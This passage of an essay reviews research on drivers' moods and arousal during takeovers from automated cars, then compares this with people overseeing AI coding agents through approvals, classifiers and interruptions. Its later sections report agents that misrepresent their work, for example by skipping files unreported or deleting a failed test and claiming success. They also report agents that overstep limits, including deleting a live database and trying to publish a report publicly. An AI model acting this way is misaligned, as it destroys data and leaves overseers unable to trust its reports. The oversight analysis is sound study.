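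It isn't clear that happiness caused the gap. Writing about a happy memory raised the group's average happiness only from 3.93 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale. That increase was not significant, and it left the group below the 4.56 that the neutral group had averaged before writing. Zieger and colleagues suggest that the students' mood may have changed without their noticing, and cite the differences in behaviour as support. But the 16 people in the happy group could have been less observant to begin with, since each student was assigned only one mood and the researchers tested awareness only after the writing.

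Mood had no significant effect on reaction time, speed, steering or lane position during the takeovers. Jerk, however, depended on both mood and the robot's reliability. Happy drivers drove more smoothly when the robot's information was always correct than when one detail in three was wrong. With the less reliable robot, angry drivers drove more smoothly than happy ones. Apparently, the same pleasant mood can go with smooth or jerky driving, depending on whether the driver has good information.

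### Angry drivers, with and without an alert

*Exploring the Influence of Driver Affective State and Auditory Display Urgency* (Sanghavi and colleagues, 2023) compared angry and neutral drivers among 36 people who played an online game between takeovers. Angry drivers drove faster and took longer to change lanes, but they responded to the alert as quickly as neutral drivers. Drivers responded faster when the alert had a higher pitch and more repetitions. The angry and neutral groups did not differ in where they looked.

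Angry drivers also turned the wheel less. *Exploring the Influence of Anger on Takeover Performance in Semi-automated Vehicles* (2020), a thesis that appears to describe the same experiment, treats this as a sign of danger. It argues that the neutral drivers' lower speeds and larger steering angles meant they had started changing lanes earlier. But at higher speed, a smaller turn of the wheel produces the same sideways acceleration, so the angry drivers' smaller steering angles may only reflect their higher speed. The speed itself is more convincing evidence of risk.

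In *Exploring driving anger-caused impairment of takeover performance among professional taxi drivers*, Pan, Payre and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effect of anger depends on who starts the takeover. They divided 47 taxi drivers into an angry group and a calm group and gave each driver three kinds of takeover in a simulator. In one the car requested the takeover, in another the driver had to start it without a request, and in the third the driver was free to leave the automation on.

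When the takeover was mandatory, with or without a request, angry drivers took longer to take over and then kept their lane less steadily. They scanned less of the road from side to side, were slower to move their eyes to a new point, and showed a weaker skin response to hazards. Pan and colleagues conclude that anger delayed the takeover by narrowing the drivers' attention and making them worse at perceiving danger.

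Angry drivers were slower to take over when they had to, but more likely to switch the automation off when the takeover was optional. They then accelerated or braked harder and refused to give way to other road users. A measure of how often drivers take over would miss the difference between required and optional takeovers, because it would count both together.

People also expect to behave this way, at least in imagined situations. In *Effect of situational factors known to elicit anger on the willingness to take over the driving activity in a highly automated vehicle*, 313 people read scenarios and rated how willing they were to take over. They were more willing when the situation on the road conflicted with the purpose of their trip, and the researchers identify anger in particular as an influence. Stated willingness is weaker evidence than taking over in a simulator, but the sample is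 much larger.

The mandatory takeover without a request is the situation in these experiments most like overseeing an AI agent that doesn't ask for help. The similarity is limited because the taxi drivers used partial automation, which requires the driver to keep watching.

Pan and colleagues compared angry drivers with calm drivers, not neutral ones. Angry and calm drivers differ in both valence and arousal, so the cause of any difference in their takeovers is harder to identify. Du, Ayoub and colleagues found tentative evidence in their 2019 experiment that calm drivers take over better than people in an ordinary mood. If they do, comparing anger with calm also makes anger look more harmful than it is. Sanghavi and colleagues used neutral drivers as their baseline, which may be one reason they found no delay.

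### How angry were they?

The strength of the anger may also explain some of the disagreement. In *Detecting sources of anger in automated driving*, Maillant, Jallais and Dabic (2025) made drivers angry by having them write about a bad memory, exposing them to irritating events on a simulated road, or both. The 47 drivers, split into four groups, reported more anger when both methods were used. Neither method alone produced significant differences in heart activity, breathing or eye movements.

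Maillant and colleagues also describe an experiment by Pan and colleagues, apparently the one with taxi drivers, that used a video clip and a personal memory together. This combination may have made drivers angrier than the single clips or writing tasks in other studies did, which would fit the experiment's clearer results.

Anger also fades quickly. In the experiment by Zieger and colleagues, the angry group's average rating on the seven-point anger scale rose from 1.06 to 3.13 after the writing and was back to 1.44 by the end of the drives. Some people in that group may therefore no longer have been angry when they took over. The experiment found no effect on reaction time or steering, but this is weak evidence about a driver who is furious at the moment of the alert.

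### Emotional instability

In *Differences in driver takeover performance and physiological responses in conditionally automated driving*, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied people's lasting tendency to have strong, changeable reactions to emotional events. They measured this trait in 42 drivers with personality questionnaires and recorded the drivers' brain and heart activity before each takeover.

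In the experiment Hajian and colleagues describe, students took over driving after watching both neutral and upsetting film clips. The more unstable students reported more unpleasant feelings and higher arousal. When they took over, they turned the wheel further, and their cars moved sideways faster and with more sideways acceleration.

So the same sad clip may hardly affect one driver's steering but clearly affect another's, and an average across drivers can hide the difference. But researchers can't assign personality at random, and drivers who score high on instability may differ in other ways that affect how they steer, such as confidence or driving experience. The result also doesn't show that calming such a driver before a takeover would help.

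### New work in 2025 and 2026

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an exact replication of the 2020 experiment or a meta-analysis of mood and takeovers. Monash University, advertising a PhD project called *Handover and emotion*, still describes the role of the driver's emotional state as "poorly understood". The project would test whether angry drivers take over too aggressively, anxious ones delay and bored ones need longer to make sense of the road. Related work has moved towards stress. *Acute stress and takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (2026), a University of Nottingham thesis, links acute stress to worse takeovers.

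Lo, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Mental States and Machine*, tested anger, sadness, happiness, distraction and fatigue, and found no effect on reaction time, decision time or accuracy. But their pilot had only six participants. They used classical music to set the mood, with Holst's *The Planets* for anger, Chopin preludes for sadness and Bach for happiness, and didn't check whether the music changed participants' moods. They acknowledge both problems, but still suggest that the lack of differences might mean their alert design works reliably whatever the driver's state. Six participants are too few to support that conclusion.

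### The results by measure

Much of the confusion arises because researchers use "takeover performance" to mean different things. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a simulator study of drivers' awareness and spare mental capacity, analysed reaction time, subjective quality and objective quality separately. Separating these measures also makes the results on mood easier to compare.

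| Measure | Pleasant states | Anger |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | Du and colleagues: no clear effect. Gu and colleagues: fastest when excited. Wang and colleagues: most often fast when calm. | Sanghavi and colleagues: no difference from neutral. Pan and colleagues: slower than calm in mandatory takeovers. |
| Acceleration and jerk | Du and colleagues: lower. Gu and colleagues: no clear effect. Zieger and colleagues: jerk depended on the robot's reliability. | Pan and colleagues: higher acceleration in optional takeovers. |
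| Minimum time to collision | Du and colleagues: slightly shorter, possibly by chance. Gu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues: shorter. | Gu and colleagues: no clear difference from other states. |
| Observers' ratings | Gu and colleagues: lower when excited than when angry, on weak evidence. Wang and colleagues: good when calm. | Wang and colleagues: among the worst. |
| Speed and lane control | Zieger and colleagues: no clear effect. | Sanghavi and colleagues: faster driving, slower lane changes. Pan and colleagues: less steady in the lane. |
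| Attention to the road | Zieger and colleagues: poorer awareness. | Pan and colleagues: narrower gaze. Sanghavi and colleagues: no difference in glances. Zieger and colleagues: as aware as neutral drivers. |

The table omits steering angle because researchers disagree on what it means. Gu and colleagues found smaller angles at higher arousal and called this gentler steering. Sanghavi and colleagues found smaller angles in angry drivers and counted them as riskier, while Huang and colleagues linked larger angles to poor control. Any of these interpretations could be right for a particular road and speed, but the angle alone can't show whether a takeover was good.

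The most consistent finding is that anger harms control. The two experiments designed to test anger both found riskier or less steady driving, even though one used a game, students' usual kind of distraction, and the other used professional drivers. The main evidence against this finding is the observers' ratings in *EmoTake*, which are statistically weak and combine anger with fear. It is unclear whether anger also slows the response.

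The evidence doesn't support any such general statement about good moods. The evidence for smoother driving comes mainly from the 2020 experiment, and Gu and colleagues, with twice as many takeovers, didn't reproduce it. The evidence that drivers in pleasant states come closer to the obstacle is somewhat more consistent, but much of it comes from one laboratory and perhaps from some of the same participants. An employer who wanted cheerful overseers because cheerful drivers take over better would first have to decide whether "better" means quicker, smoother, safer or more aware of what is going on.

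## Arousal, stress and sleepiness in driving takeovers

Arousal seems to have little effect on how soon a driver starts a takeover, although the experiments are too small to rule out a modest effect. Arousal matters more at its extremes. Very stressed drivers keep their lane less well after taking over, and drivers who have just woken up react seconds later than alert ones. The film clips in the 2020 experiment probably produced neither state.

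### Faster braking, for a moment

Some of the best evidence that arousal speeds up a driver's response comes from manual driving. In *How fleeting emotions affect hazard perception and steering while driving* (Trick, Brandigampola and Enns, 2012), 26 students followed a car at about 90 km/h in a simulator. Now and then an exciting or calm picture appeared on a dashboard screen, and the driver pressed a button to classify it as positive or negative. For a third of the pictures, the car in front slowed suddenly 250 or 500 milliseconds after the button press.

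At the shorter delay, drivers braked 23 milliseconds sooner after exciting pictures than after calm ones (p = .03). Trick and colleagues think that arousal readies the body to act by activating the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate and sweating. At the longer delay, drivers braked 23 milliseconds later after exciting pictures than after calm ones, though this could be chance (p = .09).

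The benefit was small as well as brief, since a car at 90 km/h travels 58 centimetres in the 23 milliseconds saved. Exciting pictures saved 45 milliseconds at the shorter delay, but only if they were positive.

Music can keep arousal up for longer than a picture can. Trick and colleagues cite an experiment by Brodsky in which people drove faster as the tempo of the music rose, had more collisions, crossed more lane markings and ran more red lights. These results are evidence that driving became riskier, but they don't show that reactions became quicker. Trick and colleagues also cite an experiment by Turner and colleagues in which drivers braked for red lights sooner with music at 70 decibels than with no music or with music at 60 or 80 decibels. But 70 decibels was also close to the volume they preferred, so they may have been responding more to pleasant music than to a moderate level of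 arousal.

### Does the alert cancel the advantage?

The usual explanation for the missing benefit of arousal in takeovers is that the alert makes every driver look up, so aroused drivers gain no advantage. The braking experiment supports part of this. Drivers braked 105 milliseconds sooner after seeing a picture, exciting or calm, than without one, apparently because the picture worked as a warning. That is more than four times the effect of arousal. But exciting and calm pictures both gave this warning, and arousal still made a difference. An alert may therefore have a much larger effect than arousal without removing the effect of arousal.

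The film-clip experiment was too small to detect an effect of 23 milliseconds. Its estimate of the difference in takeover time between high and low arousal has a standard error of about 100 milliseconds. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference that small requires a standard error of about 8 milliseconds (23 ÷ 2.8). Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the experiment would have needed roughly 5,000 drivers instead of 31.

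The alert also changes arousal. Du, Yang and Zhou (2020), in *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving*, had 102 students take over eight times each. Drivers given four seconds' notice blinked less and showed a stronger skin conductance response, a sign of arousal, than drivers given seven. A driver calmed by a film may not stay calm once an urgent alert sounds, so the alert could even out the differences the film produced.

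This arousal outlasts the manoeuvre. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) found in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* that steering and speed settled eight to ten seconds after a takeover, while heart rate and skin conductance took longer. In an earlier study they describe, the heart's response lasted almost a minute. This is another reason to distrust arousal ratings given soon after a takeover.

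A direct test of the explanation would vary both arousal and the presence of an alert. The experiment with taxi drivers comes closest. Angry drivers took over later than calm ones whether or not the car alerted them. If arousal helped when there was no alert, the angry drivers should have taken over sooner in that condition. But anger is unpleasant as well as arousing, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of arousal.

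Another explanation is that the first movement is nearly a reflex, so arousal can hardly speed it up. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready, for instance by putting their hands back on the wheel, hardly varied between situations. However, the film-clip experiment measured the first deliberate steering or braking, which is supposed to exclude reflexes. And in *EmoTake*, excited drivers were faster at pressing a button, a simple movement that arousal should barely have affected if this explanation were right.

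Urgency may be a better explanation. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers take longer to respond when they have more time. It distinguishes between how fast drivers can take over and how fast they want to. A driver with plenty of time may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. With four seconds' notice, most people probably respond about as fast as they can, whatever their mood. If so, arousal could matter more when drivers choose their own pace, as overseers often do. The film-clip experiment used only one time budget, so it can't show whether this is true.

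### The Yerkes–Dodson curve

Psychologists often say that performance peaks at a moderate level of arousal, so a graph of performance against arousal looks like an upside-down U. They call this the Yerkes–Dodson law, after an experiment Robert Yerkes and John Dodson published in 1908.

Yerkes and Dodson trained a few mice to enter a white box and avoid a black one, giving them an electric shock when they chose wrongly. They varied the strength of the shock and changed the lighting to make the boxes easier or harder to tell apart. They measured how quickly the mice learned, but not their arousal. When the boxes were easy to tell apart, the mice learned faster the stronger the shock, with no peak. When the task was harder, a moderate shock worked best, and the best shock was weaker for the hardest version than for the medium one.

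Later psychologists replaced the shock with motivation, then anxiety, then arousal, and replaced learning with performance of every kind. Karl Halvor Teigen, who traced these changes in 1994, criticised how loosely psychologists had come to use the law. Popular versions also often leave out task difficulty.

The curve is also hard to refute. Unless researchers say in advance where the peak lies, better performance at higher arousal fits the left side, worse performance fits the right side, and no difference fits two groups on opposite sides of the peak.

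In the film-clip experiment, high-arousal and low-arousal drivers took about equally long to respond, as they would if performance peaked at an arousal level between theirs. Takeovers with a neutral rating could have revealed such a peak, but the researchers had dropped them all. A proper test needs at least three levels of arousal and a prediction about which will produce the best performance.

Liang and colleagues also draw an upside-down U for takeovers, but theirs relates the outcome to the time budget, which is how much notice the driver gets. They propose that takeovers go badly with too little notice, improve with more, and then slowly become less efficient and comfortable if the notice is longer than needed. Their curve is not evidence for or against the idea that moderate arousal is best.

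### Stress and narrowed attention

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed a mechanism that could produce such a curve. As people become more aroused, they use fewer of the cues around them. At first they ignore irrelevant cues, which helps them concentrate. As arousal rises further, they start to miss relevant ones too. A difficult task depends on more cues, so performance on it should start to decline at a lower level of arousal. If this holds for takeovers, a stressed driver might react promptly to a stopped car straight ahead but overlook a car approaching in the next lane.

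Studies of where drivers look give mixed support to the theory that arousal narrows attention. Hajian and colleagues describe an experiment by Stephenson and colleagues in which 37 older adults rode in what seemed to be a fully self-driving car. When it stopped unexpectedly, their arousal rose and they looked longer and more often at the centre of the scene. This could reflect narrowed attention or a sensible response to the hazard, which was in the centre. Hajian and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 42 drivers in fog had wider pupils and shorter gazes after a takeover alert, which the researchers took as a sign that the drivers were processing the road better. The angry taxi drivers, who scanned less from side to side, fit the theory more closely.

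Arousal may also make it harder to choose what to do. Trick and colleagues cite a study by Di Stasi and colleagues in which highly arousing emotional warning sounds were worse than neutral ones at getting drivers to slow down and look at the relevant parts of the scene. Only the neutral sounds reduced collisions. Trick and colleagues suggest that arousal can speed up a response the driver already expects to make but interfere with choosing among several. In their own study, drivers faced one hazard and had one correct response, which was to brake. A driver taking over may have to choose between braking and changing lanes, and an overseer may have to choose between blocking one command and stopping a whole job.

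Stress is the high-arousal state that most concerns carmakers. Liu, in *Acute stress and takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, tested 30 people on simulated highways and urban roads under no, low and high stress. Their answers to an anxiety questionnaire confirmed that the three levels felt different. High stress worsened lane keeping on both kinds of road. It also made people drive more conservatively on the highway, but had no other clear effect on urban roads.

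Narrowed attention could explain the poorer lane keeping, because drivers steer partly by peripheral vision. The result also fits the falling side of the Yerkes–Dodson curve. For the whole curve to hold, drivers under low stress would have to do better than drivers under none, but the thesis's abstract reports no such benefit. Because stress is unpleasant as well as arousing, this design can't separate the effects of arousal and valence.

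Liu also trained software to recognise stress from the drivers' pulse and skin conductance. The best model was right 88% of the time on people whose data wasn't used in training. A car might therefore be able to detect stress, but the thesis didn't test whether giving stressed drivers more notice or help would improve their takeovers.

### Sleepy drivers and drivers who have just woken up

Sleep inertia is the grogginess that follows waking. In *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021) used brain-wave recordings to confirm that drivers were in stable sleep before a takeover. The drivers' takeovers were worse after sleep, and their scores on a standard rating scale fell into the range for driving errors.

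*Resync* (2021), a paper on waking people in automated vehicles, reports that sleep slowed reactions by about three seconds in Wörle's studies. Drivers were still significantly impaired with 15 seconds' notice, but 60 seconds should be enough. According to heise online's *Eyes closed in the autonomous car*, studies by the German research organisation Fraunhofer suggest that a relaxed driver with closed eyes is ready after about ten seconds, but that a sleeping driver needs at least two minutes to act safely. The estimates for sleeping drivers may differ because they use different standards for being ready.

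Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategic naps in automated driving* that a nap can eventually make a driver more alert, but only after a period in which the driver is groggy and impaired. The sleep stages a driver had reached predicted this grogginess better than the length of the nap, so limiting naps to a set number of minutes is an unreliable safeguard.

Sleepiness and having just woken up affect driving differently. In *Differential effects of driver sleepiness and sleep inertia on driving behavior*, Wörle, Metz and colleagues compared alert, sleepy and just-woken drivers during ten minutes of simulated driving. The sleepy and the just-woken drivers both had trouble holding a steady speed and lane position. Of these two groups, only the just-woken drivers slowed down to compensate, and only their lane keeping soon recovered.

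Drivers can also tire because they have nothing to do. The evidence on how long this takes is inconsistent. Gruden and colleagues cite a study by Bourrelly and colleagues in which longer automated drives led to worse takeovers. They also cite work by Feldhütter and colleagues, who found no difference in performance between 5 and 20 minutes of automation, although drivers were slower to look back at the road after 20. Twenty minutes may be too short for fatigue to affect more than how quickly drivers look back at the road.

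Giving drivers something to do may make them feel less tired without helping them take over any better. In *Impact of free-choice non-driving related activities on driver fatigue and performance* (2025), tired drivers drove significantly worse in the second of two drives. Doing an activity of their choice affected how tired they were while the car was driving, but not how well they drove afterwards.

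### How large are these effects?

Zhang and colleagues make it possible to compare the driver's state with other influences on takeover time. Their 129 studies include 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. These are some of the differences they found when they compared conditions within the same study:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time | Studies |
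|---|---|---|
| Alert with sound instead of a visual alert alone | 1.41 s faster | Five or fewer |
| Longer time budget | 1.35 s slower | Six or more |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower | Six or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of staying alert | 1.19 s slower | Five or fewer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster | Six or more |
| Alert instead of no alert | 0.58 s faster | Six or more |
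| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s slower | Five or fewer |
| Visual task with hands free | 0.29 s slower | Six or more |

The film-clip experiment does not rule out a benefit of arousal of up to about a quarter of a second, but even that would be smaller than every effect in the table. Holding a phone or lacking practice probably matters more than being excited. The three-second delay after sleep, however, is larger than any effect in the table.

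Some of these figures depend on the method. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a single model to all the studies. It predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so each influence multiplies the time instead of adding to it. Holding a device multiplies it by *e*^0.231, or 1.26, which lengthens a typical urgent takeover from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds. This 0.56-second increase is less than half the figure in the table, but still more than arousal is likely to save.

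Zhang and colleagues left sleepiness out of their meta-analysis model because many studies hadn't recorded it. They point out that crashes depend on unusually slow responses, not on the average, and that the published averages omit drivers who never responded. An average would greatly understate the danger of a sleepy driver who usually takes over in three seconds but occasionally doesn't wake up.

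Takeover time also measures only the beginning of the process. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research showing that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain awareness of their situation, so drivers who first steer or brake after 2.72 seconds may do so well before they understand what is happening. Liang and colleagues found that drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to respond, while the time budgets recommended in the same studies allowed another 6 seconds after that. Slower understanding could therefore do more harm than a slightly later first movement, and the same is likely to be true of overseers.

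The kind of hazard the driver faces may matter more than either. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), 38 drivers took back control to deal with two kinds of hazard, a pedestrian who walked into the road and a crashed car in the left lane. Beforehand, the drivers had a conversation, did a memory task or did nothing extra. With no extra task, the manoeuvre took about 15 seconds for the pedestrian and 6.5 seconds less for the crashed car. Neither the conversation nor the memory task significantly changed how long it took.

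The size of that gap depends partly on how Azimi and colleagues defined the manoeuvre. They timed it from the driver's first input until the car had stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard, and a pedestrian who stops in the road is harder to get past than a car in one lane. The comparison also isn't a test of arousal, because neither task clearly changed the drivers' baseline skin conductance or the number of spikes per minute. The estimates for the tasks are imprecise too. The 95% confidence interval for the memory task runs from 2.4 seconds shorter to 2.5 seconds longer, so the experiment can't rule out an effect of the driver's state large enough to matter on the road.

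## How a person takes back control from an AI agent

A fast first reaction matters less when a person takes over from an AI agent than when a driver takes over from a car. The overseer usually has either far more time than a driver or none at all. The harder parts are finding out that something is wrong, working out what the agent has already done, and having a stop control that works.

### Approvals, limits and written rules

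Most agent products keep a person in control in at least one of three ways. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 products as of April 2026, including the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Sixteen let the user set limits in advance, such as which folders the agent may open. Fifteen pause mid-task for the user's approval. Fourteen let the user write rules for the agent, often in ordinary language.

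An approval prompt resembles a takeover request in that the agent stops and a person has to respond, but the person has to do much less. A driver has to steer and brake after the alert, while an overseer only has to allow or reject one action, and the agent remains in control of the task either way. Prompts also arrive far more often than takeover requests. According to Wang, Li and Tian, a single request to rework a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts, one for each command or file change, which encourages people to click without reading.

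Limits set in advance cause fewer interruptions, but they tend to widen over time as people click "always allow". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules allowed any command that runs Python, which in practice allows almost anything, including deleting a folder. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a live database. Wang, Li and Tian attribute the accident to limits that were too wide, because the agent had permission to change live data during a development task.

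Written rules are the weakest of these controls when only the agent enforces them. Claude Code and Cursor both read the user's rules from a text file, but the same model that might make the mistake also has to follow the rules. A rule such as "Never delete anything without asking" therefore protects the overseer only as long as the agent takes it into account and interprets it correctly.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers choose how independently an agent works, and that its capability doesn't determine this. They define five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. If they are right, the overseer's time budget is also largely a design choice. Carmakers don't have this choice, because the car keeps approaching hazards such as roadworks while the driver takes over.

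### An automated check in place of the overseer

Developers can also take most of these decisions away from the overseer. Claude Code used to ask for approval before every command or file change, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

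A classifier, a model trained to sort actions into safe and risky, now reviews each action before it runs and lets the safe ones go ahead. When it blocks an action, Claude usually tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the software goes back to asking for approval each time. Wang, Li and Tian had found no product that used a second model to compare an agent's actions with the user's request. They concluded that the industry had settled on human judgment instead, but that conclusion was out of date within months.

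Anthropic based the change partly on an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary approval prompts. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. The testers worked in a practice environment, so people guarding their own data might have been more careful.

The commands that the classifier missed seem, if anything, to have been harder for people to catch too. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 commands. The testers had blocked only 6 of those 116, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught. The published counts are therefore little evidence that a person and a classifier would catch different mistakes.

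Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

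### Interrupting, taking the controls and undoing

An overseer can also step in while the agent is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counted how often this happened in Claude Code before the automated check became the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, though. They stopped Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks something or has to stop.)

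Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. Either way, the counts can't show how many interruptions came too late, or how often someone should have interrupted and didn't.

Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions, and 500,000 turns that ended without one, by their cause. These were the commonest reasons:

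| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped by itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To add technical context or correct something | 32% | To offer a choice of approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
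| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

The list doesn't include preventing damage as a separate reason, although some of the corrections may have prevented it. The person clearly took over the work in only 14% of the interruptions. If that share holds for experienced users, they took over the work in about 1.3% of turns (14% of 9%). Most of the other interruptions were more like a passenger correcting the driver's route than a driver grabbing the wheel.

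Browser agents have sometimes handed over the controls more literally. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, asked the user to take control of the browser to enter passwords or payment details. This had the form of a takeover request, but its purpose was privacy. Nothing was about to go wrong, and the user knew exactly what to type.

After an unplanned stop, the overseer has to find out what the agent has already done. A driver can see the car's position and speed at a glance, but an overseer may have to discover that the agent changed twelve files, started a job on a remote server and emailed a supplier. Stopping an agent halfway through a batch of changes can also leave the data in a worse state than before.

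Changes are easiest to undo in files under version control, a system that keeps earlier copies a programmer can go back to. It restores only what somebody has saved to it, and it cannot unsend the email to the supplier. Some version-control commands destroy unsaved work, so Claude Code's classifier checks for unsaved work before it lets such a command run.

### Who raises the alarm

The driver of a Level 3 car normally waits for an alert before taking back control. An agent can also alert a person by stopping to ask a question. Claude Code stops to ask more often than people interrupt it, and Anthropic found that it does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But some of these questions may be unnecessary, and Claude may fail to stop where it should.

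An alert of this kind depends on the agent detecting the problem. A car has the same weakness, since no alert sounds for cones its sensors miss. An agent may also meet an obstacle and leave it out of its report. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that two new models did this more often than their predecessor in two tests, for example by not mentioning that a file was missing. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) notes that the models did about as well as their predecessor on most other alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem of omitted obstacles in a section called "Blocker Deception".

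In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent skipped some of the files, and in about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user. So in just over half of all runs (⅔ × ⅘, or 53%), the user couldn't tell from the report that files had been skipped. Agents missed defects the researchers had planted almost twice as often in runs with misleading reports as in runs where they opened everything.

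Serious cases are rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one session, an agent removed a test it had failed to convert, then reported the tests as converted. Skipping one file in a long review might not count as severe, which probably explains much of the gap between 2% and 53%.

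The taxi drivers who had to take over without a request could see the hazard through the windscreen, but an overseer who relies on the agent's summary sees only what is in it. If the summary wrongly ticks off an item, the overseer has a reason not to look further. Being more alert would help only if it led them to open the files.

### Time budgets from zero to several days

In the 2020 film-clip experiment, the largest gap in average takeover time between any two moods was 0.19 seconds. This gap may well be due to chance. If it is real and overseers differ by the same amount, its importance depends on how much time they have to take control.

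| Situation | Time budget | 0.19 seconds as a share |
|---|---|---|
| A delete command runs without approval | Close to zero | Too late in any mood |
| A hazard in the 2020 experiment | 4 seconds | 5% |
| Harm at the end of a typical Claude Code turn | 45 seconds | 0.4% |
| Harm at the end of a ten-minute job | 10 minutes | 0.03% |
| Harm at the end of a very long Claude Code turn | 45 minutes | 0.007% |
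| A flawed plan that does harm after three days | 3 days | 0.00007% |
| A command that waits for approval | No limit | None |

These percentages have a concrete meaning. A reaction that is 0.19 seconds faster changes the outcome only if the deadline falls inside those 0.19 seconds, after the faster person has acted and before the slower one has. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between zero and *T* seconds, and *T* is longer than both reaction times, the probability of that is

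0.19 ÷ *T*

The faster reaction decides the outcome in about one case in 21 when *T* is four seconds, and in about one in 3,200 when *T* is ten minutes.

Sometimes harm builds up gradually instead of arriving at a deadline, as when an agent deletes records one after another. The extra harm from a slower reaction is then the rate of damage multiplied by the added delay. If an agent were deleting 100 records a second, an overseer who reacted 0.19 seconds later would lose 19 more. Those 19 could matter if each record were a patient's only file, but they would still be a small part of the loss if the overseer needed a minute to find the stop button.

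Mood could still affect overseers, but the first movement is a poor place to look for its effect. Suppose a bad mood slowed a person's reading by 10%. A five-minute check of the agent's work would take 30 seconds longer, which is 5% of a ten-minute budget and about the same share as 0.19 seconds out of four seconds. The 2020 experiment didn't measure anything like reading speed.

A long time budget can also leave an overseer little time to act. A driver who hears the alert has the whole budget available, but an overseer may first look at the log 40 minutes into a 45-minute job. This risk grows as agents work for longer without a break. Anthropic reports that the longest turns in Claude Code (the top one in a thousand) went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, although the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

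When an overseer approves a flawed plan, the relevant mood may be the one they were in when they approved it, not when the problem appeared. On Monday, an overseer might approve a database design that discards customers' time zones, then learn of the mistake on Thursday from a wrong invoice. Driving experiments don't have this delay, because the film, the alert and the manoeuvre all happen within minutes.

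### If the person does nothing

If the driver of a Level 3 car never responds to a takeover request, UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping at this level, requires the car to stop itself. The car may not begin this manoeuvre until ten seconds after the request, unless it has a severe fault. It switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². Stopping at that rate from 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation covers, takes about 9 seconds and 163 metres. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

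The regulation therefore gives an unresponsive driver at least ten seconds before the car starts to stop, compared with the four seconds drivers had in the 2020 experiment. A car that follows the regulation would still need its driver to react quickly in some situations, but not at every set of roadworks.

No single rule of this kind covers AI agents, so what happens depends on the settings. With manual approval, the agent waits. This is usually harmless because the agent, unlike a car on the road, isn't moving, but it can cause trouble if conditions change in the meantime. The agent that was clearing space on a company's server might wait all night for permission to delete a folder while new orders filled the rest of the disk.

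With approvals switched off, the agent keeps going. If it meets an obstacle, it may try another way instead of stopping. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude couldn't upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the software asked the user what to do next.

Some companies now plan for agents to work with nobody watching. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished work in the morning. The overseer's reaction time can't affect what those agents do overnight, but the overseer can still influence the outcome by setting limits the evening before and reading the results carefully the next day.

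### What a mistake costs

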